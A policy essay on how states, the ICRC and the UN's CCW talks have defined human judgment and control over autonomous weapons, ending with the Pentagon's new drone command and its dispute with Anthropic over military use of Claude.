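*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the UN experts, explains why the United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". The United States wants weapons to do what commanders intend, so that commanders who intend to obey the law of war can do so. It argues that talk of control can obscure this aim, because an operator may control every function of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, with hardly any judgment. It calls for "appropriate" human judgment because the right amount varies between weapons, battlefields and even the functions of a single weapon, some of which computers perform better than people.

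The reflexive operator is much like Article 36's button-presser. Article 36 took its example to show that control has to be meaningful, but the Americans concluded that control is the wrong test.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters most in the case of the farmer who arrives late. A commander who studied the valley and set a one-hour timer has exercised judgment, but has no control over what happens forty minutes after release. The American phrase allows this, though it sets no minimum level of judgment. Under the phrase alone, an official could decide that an engineer's choice of threshold, made years earlier, was an appropriate level of judgment for a simple weapon.

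### The Red Cross proposals

In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those used against human beings. It wanted states to restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and scale, and to consider allowing them only where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them in time.

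The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft wording for two of these rules. One would prohibit weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

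The second rule deals with outdated information. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers, but it may no longer be one by the time a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to change status. The rule does not help the weapon tell a tank from a harvester, so the army would still need the test results.

The ICRC gives several reasons for the ban on targeting people. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects some governments to use these weapons for policing, where the law permits force only as a last resort, and armed groups to acquire or modify them. Better recognition might reduce the danger in combat, but a more accurate weapon would be at least as attractive to an abusive police force or an armed group.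 The case for the ban therefore doesn't depend on the weapons being unreliable.

### How the UN wording changed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Their drafts came to include the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term with the one that campaigners preferred. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in 2025 the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether the law always requires direct oversight while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control before it selects a target. The term "context-appropriate" let states agree on a phrase without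 settling this question. One government could argue that control in advance is enough in an empty sea, and another could argue that a city requires someone to watch throughout.

They also disagreed about whether the phrase added anything to the law. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft presented it as a way to ensure that the weapons comply with the law of war. The chair moved it from the draft's section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

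By July 2026 the draft contained many of the conditions that supporters of delegation would want. According to the ICRC, it prohibited using weapons whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It required the functions of identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and it required weapons testing in realistic and varied surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two further safeguards, a means of deactivating the weapon and assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission parameters. But the draft did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted targets to objectives that are military by nature.

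The chair weakened the text further on 3 September to win over the remaining objectors. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on matters including manufacturing because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Another paragraph had required states to ensure that people understood the weapon, but the new version required only that people *could* understand it. In the valley, the old wording would have required someone to make sure the commander knew about the harvesters, whereas a clear test report might satisfy the new wording even if the commander never opened it.

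The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The word order had also changed. In den Bosch referred to "control and human judgment" when introducing the report to diplomats the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. With the new order, a government could argue that only the judgment has to be human, which would bring the text closer to the American position.

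According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's representative said shortly before the experts adopted the report that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase. The representative added that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. If other states share this reading, the text permits delegated control.

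The definition in the report is harder to evade. The chair explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Like the American directive, it excludes a weapon sent against a particular enemy formation but covers a weapon, such as the anti-tank weapon, that is given only a class of targets.

Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

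### China's unacceptable weapons

China supports a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapons. It set out its definition in a 2022 working paper, one of the submissions covered in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task;
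- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, as the wording suggests, it would restrict almost nothing. An army could avoid it by freezing a weapon's software or adding an off switch. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already violate the rule of distinction.

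China's account of *acceptable* weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but they must be reliable and manageable, comply with the law of war, and allow people to suspend them at any time. The anti-tank weapon belongs to neither class. It doesn't learn or attack indiscriminately, but nobody can suspend it because it has no radio.

### A proven machine under four texts

| Text | Human role | Reliability and predictability | Limits on use | Power to intervene |
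|---|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Appropriate levels of judgment | Realistic tests and few unintended attacks, with no set failure rate | Time and area that match the commander's intent | The weapon must stop or ask if it cannot keep to its limits |
| ICRC proposals | Judgment and control over the attack | Effects that people can understand, predict and explain | No human targets, only objects that are military by nature, and limits on time, area and scale | Supervision and timely deactivation |
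| UN drafts, summer 2026 | Judgment and control | Adequately predictable and reliable functions | Effects that people can anticipate and limit | A means to deactivate, and only humans may change targets |
| China's 2022 paper, on acceptable weapons | Human control | Reliable and manageable | Compliance with the law of war | People can suspend the weapon at any time |

No text in the table is more open than the American directive to the idea that reliability can justify delegation. The directive would allow an army to delegate the attack in the valley, provided that senior officials accepted the test results and the weapon stayed within its set time and area. It would also allow an equally proven weapon that selected soldiers as targets.

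The ICRC would reject the weapon aimed at soldiers, whatever its error rate. It might accept the anti-tank weapon in an area without civilians, but probably only with a radio link, since a timer alone does not let anyone intervene if the situation changes.

The UN text leaves the question open. It does not ban targeting people, and a commander can largely anticipate and limit the effects of a well-tested weapon with a short timer. Whether the commander's decisions before release count as enough control depends on whose reading of the text prevails. China's paper leaves a similar gap, because a weapon that nobody can suspend fails the paper's test for acceptable weapons but does not meet its definition of unacceptable ones.

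### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to make the next decision. Austria wanted it to start treaty negotiations, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. The ICRC wanted those negotiations held in 2027. Britain and China welcomed the expert report and favoured a new mandate that states could agree on by consensus, without committing themselves in advance to a treaty.

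*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding instrument. The US working paper of 4 November argued that states could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that suitable autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians.

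The point about speed is reasonable, since a treaty that named today's sensors would soon be outdated. But a treaty could set general duties, such as a ban on targeting people, and leave technical standards to a document that states revise more often. The claim about civilians may be true of some weapons, which would support using them, but it doesn't show that other weapons need no limits.

Russia went further in September, when its delegate told the United Nations meeting that existing law fully applies and that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but holds that each state should choose the form of that control, which means a government could call almost any arrangement human control.

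The conference ended a day late, on 21 November, with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the weakened outcome to Russian opposition. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called it "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

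The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries favour a binding instrument, more than Reuters counts, and that only about a dozen oppose one. Under the CCW's consensus rule, those dozen can still block it. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, though Russia calls other forums counterproductive. A treaty outside the CCW could be stricter, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out. Major military powers never joined the mine treaty, and several European states have recently left it.

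### Who decides that a machine is proven?

The directive leaves this decision to Pentagon officials, who are also trying to field autonomous weapons quickly. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

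The memo's mission statement covers building and sustaining affordable uncrewed systems, adapting quickly and "winning the cost exchange". It contains no standard for human judgment, and the Pentagon has announced no separate rules for it at the new command. The existing directive applies to the whole department, so it would cover the command unless the Pentagon changes it. The command's success will probably depend on how many drones it fields and how cheaply, which gives its leaders a reason to see slow testing as an obstacle.

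Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a February 2026 statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that it must be free to use the model for every lawful purpose and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

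The courts have split over the designation. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

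These rulings concern free speech and the security of military supplies and do not settle whether Claude or any other model is reliable enough to select targets.

The government has a good argument that it should have the authority to decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army can't plan a campaign around a supplier that may withdraw its consent. But the government also needs evidence to decide well, and a developer may know about failures that the army's tests never produced. A supplier's warning against a use of its own product deserves attention, because suppliers usually gain by overstating what their products can do. Anthropic may have other motives, including protecting its reputation, and it knows less than the army about how soldiers would use the model. Its refusal also can't keep an unreliable system out of a weapon if the Pentagon can buy another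 company's model.

Independent testers could examine the company's warning and the army's plans, then publish a failure rate for each weapon and mission. In the United States, that work would fall largely to the testing office that Hegseth cut in 2025.
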